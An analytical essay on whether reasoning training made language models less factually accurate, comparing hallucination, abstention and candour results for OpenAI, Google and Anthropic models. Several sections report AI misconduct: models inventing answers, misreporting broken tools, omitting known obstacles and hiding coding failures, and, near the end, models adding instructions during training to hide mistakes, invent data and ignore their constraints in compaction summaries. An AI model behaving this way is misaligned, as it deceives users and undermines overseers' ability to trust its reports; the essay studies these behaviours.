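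OpenAI had a monitoring model read the chains of thought from a large sample of conversations representative of ordinary use, to measure how often the models deceived people. It flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On a separate set of labelled conversations, OpenAI estimated that 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and that it caught 84% of the deceptive responses. gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 in one category. It more often decided not to cite sources when the system prompt required citations, though in many of those cases it had no relevant source.

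### Separating the honesty training from everything else

OpenAI changed more than the rewards for accuracy and honesty. For example, it introduced a new form of safety training, and it may have changed the pretrained network, the data and the amount of reinforcement learning. It published no version of gpt-5-thinking without the honesty training.

gpt-5-main provides a rough control, since it should have benefited from many of the general improvements to the GPT-5 family. On ChatGPT traffic, its share of false claims was 26% lower than GPT-4o's, while gpt-5-thinking's was 65% lower than o3's. General improvements, including better use of search, could therefore account for a good part of the fall on that test.

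They explain less of the fall on biographies. Without search, 6.9% of gpt-5-main's claims were false, compared with 5.6% of GPT-4o's. Whatever cut the rate from 24.2% to 3.7% between o3 and gpt-5-thinking therefore seems to have been specific to the reasoning models. The honesty training is an obvious possible cause, but correcting some other fault in o3's training would produce the same result.

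Health advice is another area that improved after OpenAI worked on it. OpenAI listed it among three common uses of ChatGPT that it had worked to improve, and found that gpt-5-thinking hallucinated about an eighth as often as o3 in difficult health conversations. Here too, o3 did better overall than GPT-4o. On the hard portion of HealthBench, a test that scores responses to health questions, GPT-4o scored 0.0%, o3 31.6% and gpt-5-thinking 46.2%.

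### How much of the fall came from abstaining

Every SimpleQA question has a short, definite answer, so the results can show whether a model knows more or guesses less. The first two columns of figures below are OpenAI's, and the others are calculated from them. The last column shows how often a model guessed when it could have abstained, measured as wrong answers divided by all questions it did not answer correctly.

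| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Wrong, when not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 93% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |

The larger reasoning model changed little. The rate of wrong answers fell by six percentage points from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, five because the model abstained more and one because it got more questions right. OpenAI calls this improvement "slight". When gpt-5-thinking didn't have the right answer, it still gave a wrong one about nine times in ten. OpenAI's published figures for o3 itself also differ by five points, from 51% wrong answers in April to 46% in August, when it used the latest version of the model. That difference is almost as large as the one between o3 and gpt-5-thinking.

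The smaller model, which Kalai and colleagues used as their example, gave two thirds fewer wrong answers than its predecessor. It also gave slightly fewer right answers, so the whole drop in wrong answers came from abstaining more often, not from knowing more.

The abstentions were well chosen, though. Deleting 51 of o4-mini's 99 answers per 100 questions at random would remove about 12 right answers and 39 wrong ones. gpt-5-thinking-mini instead gave two fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. It must have been fairly good at detecting which questions it would get wrong, and it used this to decide when to abstain, which o4-mini did not do. The ability to abstain did recover, even though the model's knowledge did not increase.

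It is unclear why the larger model didn't recover in the same way. Kalai and colleagues point out that it can be easier for a small model to recognize its limits. A model with no ability in Māori can decline any question in Māori, while one with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. This may partly explain the difference. OpenAI may also have decided that users of its best model would prefer an attempted answer to none.

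In either case, the same company released the two models on the same day, and both learned to reason through reinforcement learning. One abstained on about two thirds of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and the other on about one in nine. Neither reasoning training alone nor the date of the training recipe can explain that difference.

### Factual accuracy in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 a month later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) has no hallucination results, so GPT-5.1's figures come from the documents released with GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 as "on par with" its predecessors, or "slightly better", on prompts from ChatGPT.

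The numbers come from two news reports. Techboyis' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (2025), a repost of a Mashable article, gives what it calls average hallucination rates. Lyubimova's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* lists false claims and responses with a major error separately. The reports don't fully explain what each figure measures, but readers can work it out from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), which reports that 91.2% of GPT-5.1's answers were free of errors with search and 87.3% without. The remaining 8.8% and 12.7% match the numbers in the two reports. All three rows below are for the reasoning versions of the models.

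| Measure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error, with search | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Responses with a major error, with search | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| Responses with a major error, without search | 16.8% | 12.7% | 10.9% |

Without search, each model did better than the one before. With search, GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 did better than both. The launch post reports somewhat higher error rates for GPT-5.2 than these, 6.1% with search and 12.0% without. On those figures, its improvement over GPT-5.1 without search was only 0.7 percentage points.

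These figures can't be combined with the earlier ones to show a single trend from o3 to GPT-5.2. In August, OpenAI found errors in 4.5% of GPT-5's claims and a major error in 4.8% of its responses. In December, the figures for GPT-5 were 1.1% and 7.3%, so OpenAI had presumably changed the prompts, the grader or the version of the model. The December results also do not include o3.

However, GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-5.1 on the AA-Omniscience index, a test from outside OpenAI. *GPT-5.2 is frontier only for the frontier*, a review of the model, notes that the score fell from +2 to −4. The index penalises a wrong answer as heavily as it rewards a right one, so frequent guessing lowers the score. OpenAI's measures mostly reflect everyday requests, many of which don't test the limits of what the model knows.

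Kinds of training other than RLVR can also reduce factual accuracy. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model's score on a test of mental health conversations rose from 0.27 to 0.93. On SimpleQA, its wrong answers rose from 49% to 52% and its right answers fell from 46% to 44%, the same figures OpenAI had given for GPT-4o. The change on SimpleQA is small, and some of it may be chance.

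### The return of invented answers

OpenAI repeated several of its deception tests on the later models, and the results were less steady than those for factual accuracy. In the table below, the figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from OpenAI's August card and the others from its December card. All are percentages of responses, and lower is better.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
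| Missing image, strict answer format | 87 (all formats) | 9 (all formats) | 34.3 | 88.8 |
| Missing image, lenient answer format | – | – | 34.1 | 54 |
| Broken search tool | 61 | 11 | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47 | 17 | 17.6 | 25.6 |
| ChatGPT traffic | 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 1.6 |

The missing-image test had shown the largest improvement from o3 to GPT-5, but most of that improvement was gone within four months. According to the two cards, in August OpenAI counted responses it classified as deceptive, and in December it counted any attempt to answer. This change could explain some of the rise in failures from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, but not the rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, because OpenAI tested those two models in the same way.

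OpenAI found that some of the prompts demanded a strict format, such as "Only output an integer". A model can't obey that instruction and also say that the image is missing, and GPT-5.2 tended to obey. This explains why it invented answers more often on strict prompts (88.8%) than on lenient ones (54%). But GPT-5.1's rate was 34% on both, so GPT-5.2 had also become more willing to invent an answer when the format allowed it to say that the image was missing.

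We would expect this kind of conflict from the covariance calculation. If a developer rewards strict obedience to format on tasks where an answer always exists, responses that break the format to report a problem will score below average and become less common. OpenAI hasn't said how it trained GPT-5.2 to follow instructions, so we can only guess whether this happened. But it did describe the trade-off between following instructions strictly and other goals as an open problem.

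OpenAI is less concerned about the rise on coding tasks. Some of it came from cases where the task didn't match the code GPT-5.2 had been given, and the model tried to write the whole program from scratch. OpenAI calls this "arguably benign" because the model was attempting the task, not falsely claiming success.

On ChatGPT traffic, however, GPT-5.1's rate of 7.7% was worse than o3's, though GPT-5.2 then had the lowest rate of the four models. Some of GPT-5.1's deception took new forms. Earlier research found two of them, including using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) later added both to the company's checks.

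The review of GPT-5.2 takes the mixed results as a sign that OpenAI had concentrated on common tasks while the model's underlying tendency to deceive got modestly worse. That explanation doesn't quite fit the unchanged result for broken search tools, but it fits the rest of the table well, where the model improved in ordinary conversations and did worse in situations that users rarely create.

### A recovery that fits two explanations

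The fall in false claims from o3 to GPT-5 is strong evidence that a reasoning model need not be less truthful than the ordinary model it replaces. On biographies without search, o3 had done much worse than GPT-4o, but gpt-5-thinking did better than both. The fall can't rule out the weaker claim that reasoning training inherently does some damage, because gpt-5-thinking had other training that could have offset it.

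The drop alone is also not enough to choose between the coverage and early recipes positions, because both predict improvement in behaviours that OpenAI had trained for directly.

The drop is better explained by what OpenAI's training covered than by an early fault fading. Deception fell most in the situations that OpenAI had built into training and much less on AbstentionBench. False claims fell steeply in the open-ended answers that OpenAI had focused on, but gpt-5-thinking still guessed at short questions almost as often as o3 had. A fading fault is harder still to square with the later GPT-5.2, which again invented answers about missing images even though OpenAI already knew how to prevent this.

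This evidence is weaker than a direct experiment, which OpenAI has not published. The experiment would be to train gpt-5-thinking again with the same network, data and reinforcement learning, but without the impossible tasks or the training against hallucination. If its error rates rose to o3's level, the improvement would have depended on that extra training, and if they stayed low, some other difference from o3 would explain it.

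## How often do models released since GPT-5 make things up?

OpenAI changes its prompts and graders between releases, and its hallucination results cover only its own models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, has run a test of factual knowledge since November 2025. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *AA-Omniscience*.

Artificial Analysis (2025) made the test penalize wrong answers, for much the same reason that Kalai and colleagues want other tests to. When the test launched, all but three of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones.

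### How AA-Omniscience works

The original version had 6,000 expert-level questions on business, law, health, the humanities, science and engineering, and software, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. Models answer from memory, without search tools. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models.

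Some of the questions are public, so a developer could train on them, but this doesn't seem to have affected the results much. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

Each response counts as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Artificial Analysis publishes three measures:

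accuracy = correct / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

net score = percentage correct − percentage incorrect

The net score is the index on which GPT-5.2 fell below GPT-5.1. It deducts one point for a wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The hallucination rate, which was 89% for gpt-5-thinking in OpenAI's SimpleQA results, covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly.

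A low rate doesn't mean few errors. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 24 | 16 | 60% | 36 |
| B | 20 | 32 | 48 | 40% | −12 |

Model B has a lower hallucination rate than model A, but it makes eight more errors and gets a third as many answers right. Model A is more likely to guess when it lacks the answer, but it lacks the answer much less often.

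A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model running without reasoning, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, at 1%. A model that small can't hold much expert knowledge, so its low rate doesn't mean it would be useful for answering factual questions.

### OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6.2

Most reasoning models now have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. OpenAI's highest settings are "high", "xhigh" and "max". The table gives each result's setting where it is known. All results come from the original version of the test except GPT-6.2 Astra's, which comes from version 1.1.

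| Model | Effort | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | high | about 35% | 51% | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | about 50% | 89% | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | xhigh | 57% | 86% | 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | max | about 58% | 92% | 39 |
| GPT-6 Astra | max | about 62% | 51% | 19 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | 66% or more | 59% | 20 or fewer |

The last column is calculated from the two before it, and GPT-5.1's accuracy from its hallucination rate and its net score of +2. The figures for GPT-5.4 come from Aigazine's *OpenAI GPT-5.4 shows 50% knowledge accuracy but 89% hallucination rate*, and those for GPT-5.5 from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*. Aigazine is not a strong source, but its numbers imply a net score of about 6, which fits The Decoder's report that GPT-5.5 scored 20, a gain of 14 points.

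The accuracies of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are estimates. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) describes Sol as slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 and more prone to hallucinate. Artificial Analysis (2026) later found GPT-6 Astra four points more accurate than Sol. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so GPT-6.2 Astra should be at least as accurate as Claude Opus 5.5, at 66%.

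Somewhere between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI's models became much more likely to guess when they couldn't answer correctly, and they stayed that way until GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.1 guessed on 51% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and GPT-5.5 guessed on 86%. But GPT-5.5 gave only about four more wrong answers per 100 questions, because it answered far more of them correctly. GPT-6 Astra's rate was back to 51%, and it gave about 14 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than GPT-5.1.

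Among OpenAI's large models, abstention recovered most clearly between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Wrong answers fell by about 20 per 100 questions. Accuracy rose by only four points, so at most four of those became right answers, and the rest became abstentions or partly correct answers. Artificial Analysis points out that Astra made this change without losing accuracy. gpt-5-thinking-mini had lost a little when it made a similar change a year earlier.

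GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is eight points higher than GPT-6 Astra's. The new version of the test may account for some of the difference, but it probably didn't raise rates in general. Claude Fable 5.1 was tested on both versions, and its accuracy and net scores imply a rate of about 73% on the old one and 69% on the new one, though rounding could shift either figure by a few points. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%.

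More reasoning didn't clearly help either. On the September leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at xhigh, and it scored no better at max.

### Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developers

The differences between companies in autumn 2026 were larger than most of the changes between OpenAI's models. Everything in the next table comes from version 1.1.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct |
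|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% | at most 49% | 2–4% | at least 49% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | 59% | 66% or more | 20% or less | 14% or less |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | max | 69% | 68% | 22% | 10% |

The rates for the first four models are Artificial Analysis's, with that for Claude Opus 5.5 coming from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Where Artificial Analysis gives a net score and a hallucination rate, the other columns follow from them. If a model gets a% of the questions right and has a rate of h, then

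net score = a − h × (100 − a)

Carbon has a net score of 54 and a rate of 0.11, so its accuracy is about 59%. The same calculation gives 65% for Opus 5.5, close to its published accuracy of 66% at a slightly lower effort setting. Argon's net score was outside the top three, so it was at most 46, which means its accuracy was at most about 49%.

Argon had the lowest rate in the table partly because it gave far fewer answers. It left at least 49 of every 100 questions without a full answer, while Opus 5.5 left about 17. Carbon, released a month after Argon, had a higher rate but got at least ten more questions right per 100, and its net score was the best of any model at the time.

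Opus 5.5 gives about seven more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, but also about 13 more wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That is usually true in law or medicine, but someone who checks every answer anyway may prefer Opus.

Google's earlier models were among the most prone to guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy of any model in November 2025 and a hallucination rate of 88%. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the rate was 38 points lower for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The successor's net score of 33 implies an accuracy of about 55%, almost the same as the 56% that Artificial Analysis listed for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in April 2026. So the newer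 model gave about as many correct answers as the older one, but about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 39. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) also attributes part of the next model's improvement to lower hallucination.

Anthropic's rates rose instead, from 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 to 50% for Opus 5.5 in October. Opus 4.7's net score of 26 implies that it got about 46% of the questions right and 20% wrong. Opus 5.5 got only about 17% wrong, even though its version of the test left out the easiest questions. Like model A in the invented example, it guesses more often when it doesn't know the answer but makes fewer errors overall.

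Two open-weight Chinese models had rates that were far apart a few months earlier. Secondhand reports from June 2026 put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 94% and GLM-5.2 at 28%, without their accuracy or effort settings. Without the accuracy figures, we can't tell which model gave more wrong answers, but they clearly handled questions beyond their knowledge very differently.

### OpenAI's own results for GPT-6

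OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each score is that model's best at any effort setting.

This benchmark probably tests whether a model makes misleading claims about what it can do, rather than its knowledge of the world. OpenAI lists it among its alignment results, and the same post describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" that measures such claims. In one evaluation, OpenAI found Astra three times less likely than Sol to misstate its capabilities, which is close to the 2.9-fold difference between 12.2% and 4.2% on this benchmark. If these are all the same test, a model fails by claiming to have a tool it lacks, for instance, and getting a date or a legal precedent wrong doesn't affect its score.

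OpenAI also changed the scores after posting them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post and found that Astra's score changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours, then went back to 4.2%, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Sol's score was 2.9 times Astra's in one version and 4.7 times in the other. OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items.

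OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measured how often a new response contained any error and how often it repeated the reported one. Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones, with the largest gains at very low reasoning settings. OpenAI published the rates only in a chart and warns that they are much higher than in ordinary use because the conversations are unusually prone to hallucination.

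Choosing conversations in this way may favour a new model. If some of the reported errors were Sol's, the test includes questions selected because Sol failed on them, but none selected because Astra did. A new model that is just as error-prone as Sol overall could therefore score better on this set. A random sample of conversations would avoid the problem.

OpenAI also tested whether the models were honest about their own work, with both at maximum reasoning effort. When a task needed web search and the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra. In coding tasks selected to tempt models into dishonesty, Sol's final messages were misleading four times as often as Astra's. These tests follow on from the tests of broken tools and impossible coding tasks that OpenAI used for GPT-5.

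### Why the company's numbers and the outside rate can both be right

OpenAI and Artificial Analysis agree that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI reports few or falling errors for a model that guesses on more than half of the expert questions it can't answer correctly, which needs explaining.

Most of the explanation is how often a model lacks the answer. A model that knows the answers to 90 of 100 everyday questions and guesses wrongly on 60% of the other ten would make six errors. A later model that knows 97 of the answers and still guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest would make 1.8 errors on average. The company could truthfully report that errors had fallen by 70%, although the hallucination rate hadn't changed. On a harder 100-question test where the later model knew only 65 of the answers, the same rate would produce 21 errors.

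Search makes the difference larger because ChatGPT can often look up information the model lacks. The outside rate is more informative for someone who runs a model without search or asks about things that are hard to find online.

The two kinds of test also give developers different targets. A company can do well on everyday prompts by training a larger model with better search, without teaching it to abstain. The Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking of models by Artificial Analysis, does give some credit for not guessing. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the total score, and the absence of hallucination makes up 5%. If GPT-6.2 Astra could lower its hallucination rate from 59% to Carbon's 11% without losing accuracy, it would gain 2.4 points. That would be a useful gain, since Google's newest model leads Carbon by only one point, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google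 continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

### Guessing among models that all learned to reason

All the models in the autumn comparison are reasoning models, and their rates run from 4% to about 69%, so reasoning training doesn't determine how often a model guesses. Gemini 4 Carbon is especially hard to reconcile with the strong form of the inherent damage position, because it has a low rate and high accuracy, and it ranked first in the Intelligence Index when it was released. The weaker form could still be true, because Google may have used other training to offset a tendency to guess that reasoning training created.

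The early recipes position fits poorly with the order of events. If guessing had been a fault of the first reasoning models, it should have faded as developers gained experience. But OpenAI's rate rose from 51% with GPT-5.1 to about 90% in the next models in the table, and it was still 92% in July 2026, more than a year after o3. It then dropped to 51% in a single release and rose again with GPT-6.2. Google cut its rate from 88% to 4% in less than a year, but the rate rose slightly with Carbon.

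The rate would probably swing like this if it depended on choices that each company makes anew for each model, such as how training scores an abstention, so the swings favour the coverage position. However, none of the companies has published the rewards used to train these models, and a different mix of pretraining data or instruction tuning could also change how readily a model guesses. AA-Omniscience compares finished models, so it can't separate these causes.

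Accuracy, by contrast, rose with every OpenAI model in the table, from about 35% to at least 66%, including the ones that guessed most. Artificial Analysis has found that accuracy on this test correlates closely with model size, so larger models probably explain much of the increase, and reasoning training may have contributed little. But reasoning training didn't stop OpenAI's models from recalling more facts, even in the releases where they became less likely to say so when they didn't know an answer.

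## Have skills without an answer key recovered too?

A fall in hallucinations is a poor guide to abilities that are harder to check than facts, such as writing, professional judgement and candour (how honestly a model reports on its own work). There is less evidence about these abilities, and much of it compares models with people. A model that writes worse than a professional has not necessarily regressed, since it may still write better than any earlier model.

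### Writing

In January 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a town hall for developers that the company had "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing by putting coding and reasoning first, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He was responding to users' complaints that the writing was "unwieldy". He called the decision a trade-off in how the company used its resources, and said that later GPT-5 models should write better than GPT-4.5.

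GPT-4.5, a chat model released in February 2025, had no reasoning training. By treating it as the standard to beat, Altman implied that GPT-5.2 wrote worse than a model ten months older. This compares models from before and after reasoning training, but GPT-4.5 was also OpenAI's largest chat model at the time and may have written well for that reason. Altman's remark also isn't a measurement, but companies seldom have a motive to invent faults in their own products, so the regression was probably real.

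Its cause is less clear. GPT-5.2 may have had less training in writing than earlier models, which would make it write worse even if reinforcement learning on code and mathematics did no harm. Alternatively, the reinforcement learning may have eroded a skill the model already had. Altman attributed the decline to where the company put its effort, which fits the first possibility better. But a company that focuses on coding and reasoning probably also does more RLVR, so erosion is also possible. In the closest controlled test, where Yin and colleagues added RLVR on mathematics after chat training, any erosion was modest.

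By September 2026, some readers were happy with the writing of OpenAI's models again. *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable*, a newsletter's review of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model produced writing the reviewers wanted to keep. Astra wrote the first draft of the review in a single attempt, and a colleague thought a human had written it. But this is only one draft, and writing can pass for human without being good. The reviewers also complained that Astra tended to add unnecessary text and interface elements. Their experience is encouraging, but it can't establish that Astra writes better than GPT-4.5, as Altman had promised its predecessors would.

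Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, examined a model's writing more closely in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Anson Ho, a researcher there, asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article that Ho had already published, about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Claude received the idea for the article, the survey questions, the outcomes and all the results, and could read earlier articles to learn the house style.

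The first draft had no graphs or links to sources, left out some of the survey questions, and put the description of the respondents near the end. It also gave an unsupported explanation for why forecasters had underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test. Ho then made about forty comments over two rounds, as colleagues do on Ho's own drafts. Claude added the graphs and links, but new problems appeared, and the prose was still stilted and often inaccurate. Ho decided it would be easier to start again.

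This is evidence of a shortfall, not a regression, because Ho had no earlier model's attempt to compare with Claude's, and Ho thinks AI writing has improved greatly over the last few years. Ho also thought Claude's data analysis, graphs and ignorance of what Ho wanted held it back more than its prose did. Even so, Ho gave only a 5% chance that a model would manage such an article by the end of 2026, with the chance reaching 50% around late 2028 or early 2029.

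These cases don't establish a trend. OpenAI said its models' writing got worse with GPT-5.2, and reviewers later liked Astra's, but nobody in these accounts gave both models the same assignment and asked readers to choose. The articles and reviews also provide little evidence about fiction or poetry, where readers disagree more about what is good. The timing matters to the dispute because OpenAI released GPT-5.2 more than a year after its first reasoning model, so this decline wasn't a fault of the earliest training methods.

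### Professional judgement

Epoch AI has since turned Ho's experiment into a regular test on its staff's work, such as planning research projects. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results by hand against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

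The best models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

One of the failures shows why such work is hard to check automatically. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra limited responses to so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A program could have confirmed the 22% figure without detecting that the experiment was badly designed. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a graph too crowded to read easily, despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style,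 while a human designer made a simple one.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in November. None met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. The scores in the table are the average percentage of Epoch's requirements met.

| Developer | October 2026 | November 2026 |
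|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1: 65% | Fable 5.2: 82% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra: 65% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% |

If Epoch kept the tasks and grading the same, this is a before-and-after comparison for both companies, and neither company's model got worse. Anthropic's model improved by 17 points within weeks, while OpenAI's didn't improve. Yet Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. Two models can therefore be equally good at those tasks but far apart on work that a person has to judge, so progress on the first kind doesn't carry over to the second at a fixed rate.

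The size of the gap is uncertain, however, because the test has only 11 tasks. An average difference of 17 points comes to 187 points in total, and two tasks could account for nearly all of that if one model did almost perfectly on both and the other failed them completely.

Hong also reports that in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference may partly explain why they relied on their first attempts, since a researcher who overrates their own work has little reason to revise it.

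OpenAI had presented GPT-6.2 very differently, promising "Professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Some outside evidence is more favourable to the company than Epoch's. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design. Their tasks come from 14 specialist suppliers, while Epoch's come from one research organisation. Astra may suit a bank better than a think tank, and neither test alone can show which model has better professional judgement.

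Results for freelance work cover a longer period. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects in areas such as architecture, graphic design and animation. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's version, and count the project as automated if the agent's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects when the test came out. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%.

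These scores are low but have risen quickly. According to a reader's comment on the post by Hong and colleagues, there were 240 projects and GPT-5 originally scored 1.7%, so OpenAI's models would have gone from completing four projects to completing 15. Some of the rise may have come from the Center for AI Safety's improvements to the scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working on a task. But a model whose design skills were steadily eroding would be unlikely to finish several times as many design projects. The result is evidence against the strong form of the inherent damage position, but not against the weaker form.

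Original research is even further removed from tasks with a reference answer. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test based on two unpublished papers. Agents received each paper's main research question and thousands of dollars' worth of access to AI models, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents fell short, as the title indicates, but they were measured against human papers, so this result too is compatible with steady improvement from one model to the next.

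### Candour about a model's own work

In ordinary use, it is hard to check whether a model has reported honestly on its work, because the person who requested the work often doesn't know what went wrong. Testers who plant an obstacle do know, so honest reporting has an answer key in some tests. OpenAI used this approach to train GPT-5, giving it impossible tasks, and GPT-6 Astra later did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on similar tests.

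The next release, however, was worse at reporting obstacles. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". According to the card's main findings, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This is a regression in the strict sense, because OpenAI compared the new models directly with their predecessor.

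A model can hallucinate less and become less candid at the same time, because it can leave out an obstacle without making anything up. For example, a model might repair a program and then find that it can't run the tests because they need a password. If it reports the repair without mentioning the tests, every sentence in its report may be true. The report would pass a check for false claims and still mislead the user.

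The size of the regression is harder to establish. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a report in The New Stack that OpenAI's tests found GPT-6.2 Astra "twice as likely to hide coding failures". Owen notes that the headline doesn't name the comparison model, and the figure may come from a different test than the one on omitted obstacles. A doubling could also mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%. If the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, and if the test resembles the one on which GPT-5.6 Sol misled users four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.2 Astra lost a third of GPT-6 Astra's improvement over Sol and still misleads users about half as often as Sol.

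Mowshowitz also worries about the tests on which the new models only matched GPT-6 Astra, arguing that tests become more misleading over time and keeping models honest gets harder, so an unchanged score means developers are falling behind. That is a reasonable concern about safety, but an unchanged score on the same test isn't evidence that a model has become worse at what the test measures, even if people now rely on it for more difficult work.

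OpenAI had provided a different kind of evidence in September 2026 by disclosing six incidents involving unreleased models or training runs. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) describes several in which models hid or invented something. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to hide mistakes and to invent missing data without admitting it. An unreleased model related to Astra added unauthorised instructions to its compaction summaries, the notes that condense a model's earlier work so it can continue a long task. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries, some with instructions to ignore the model's constraints.

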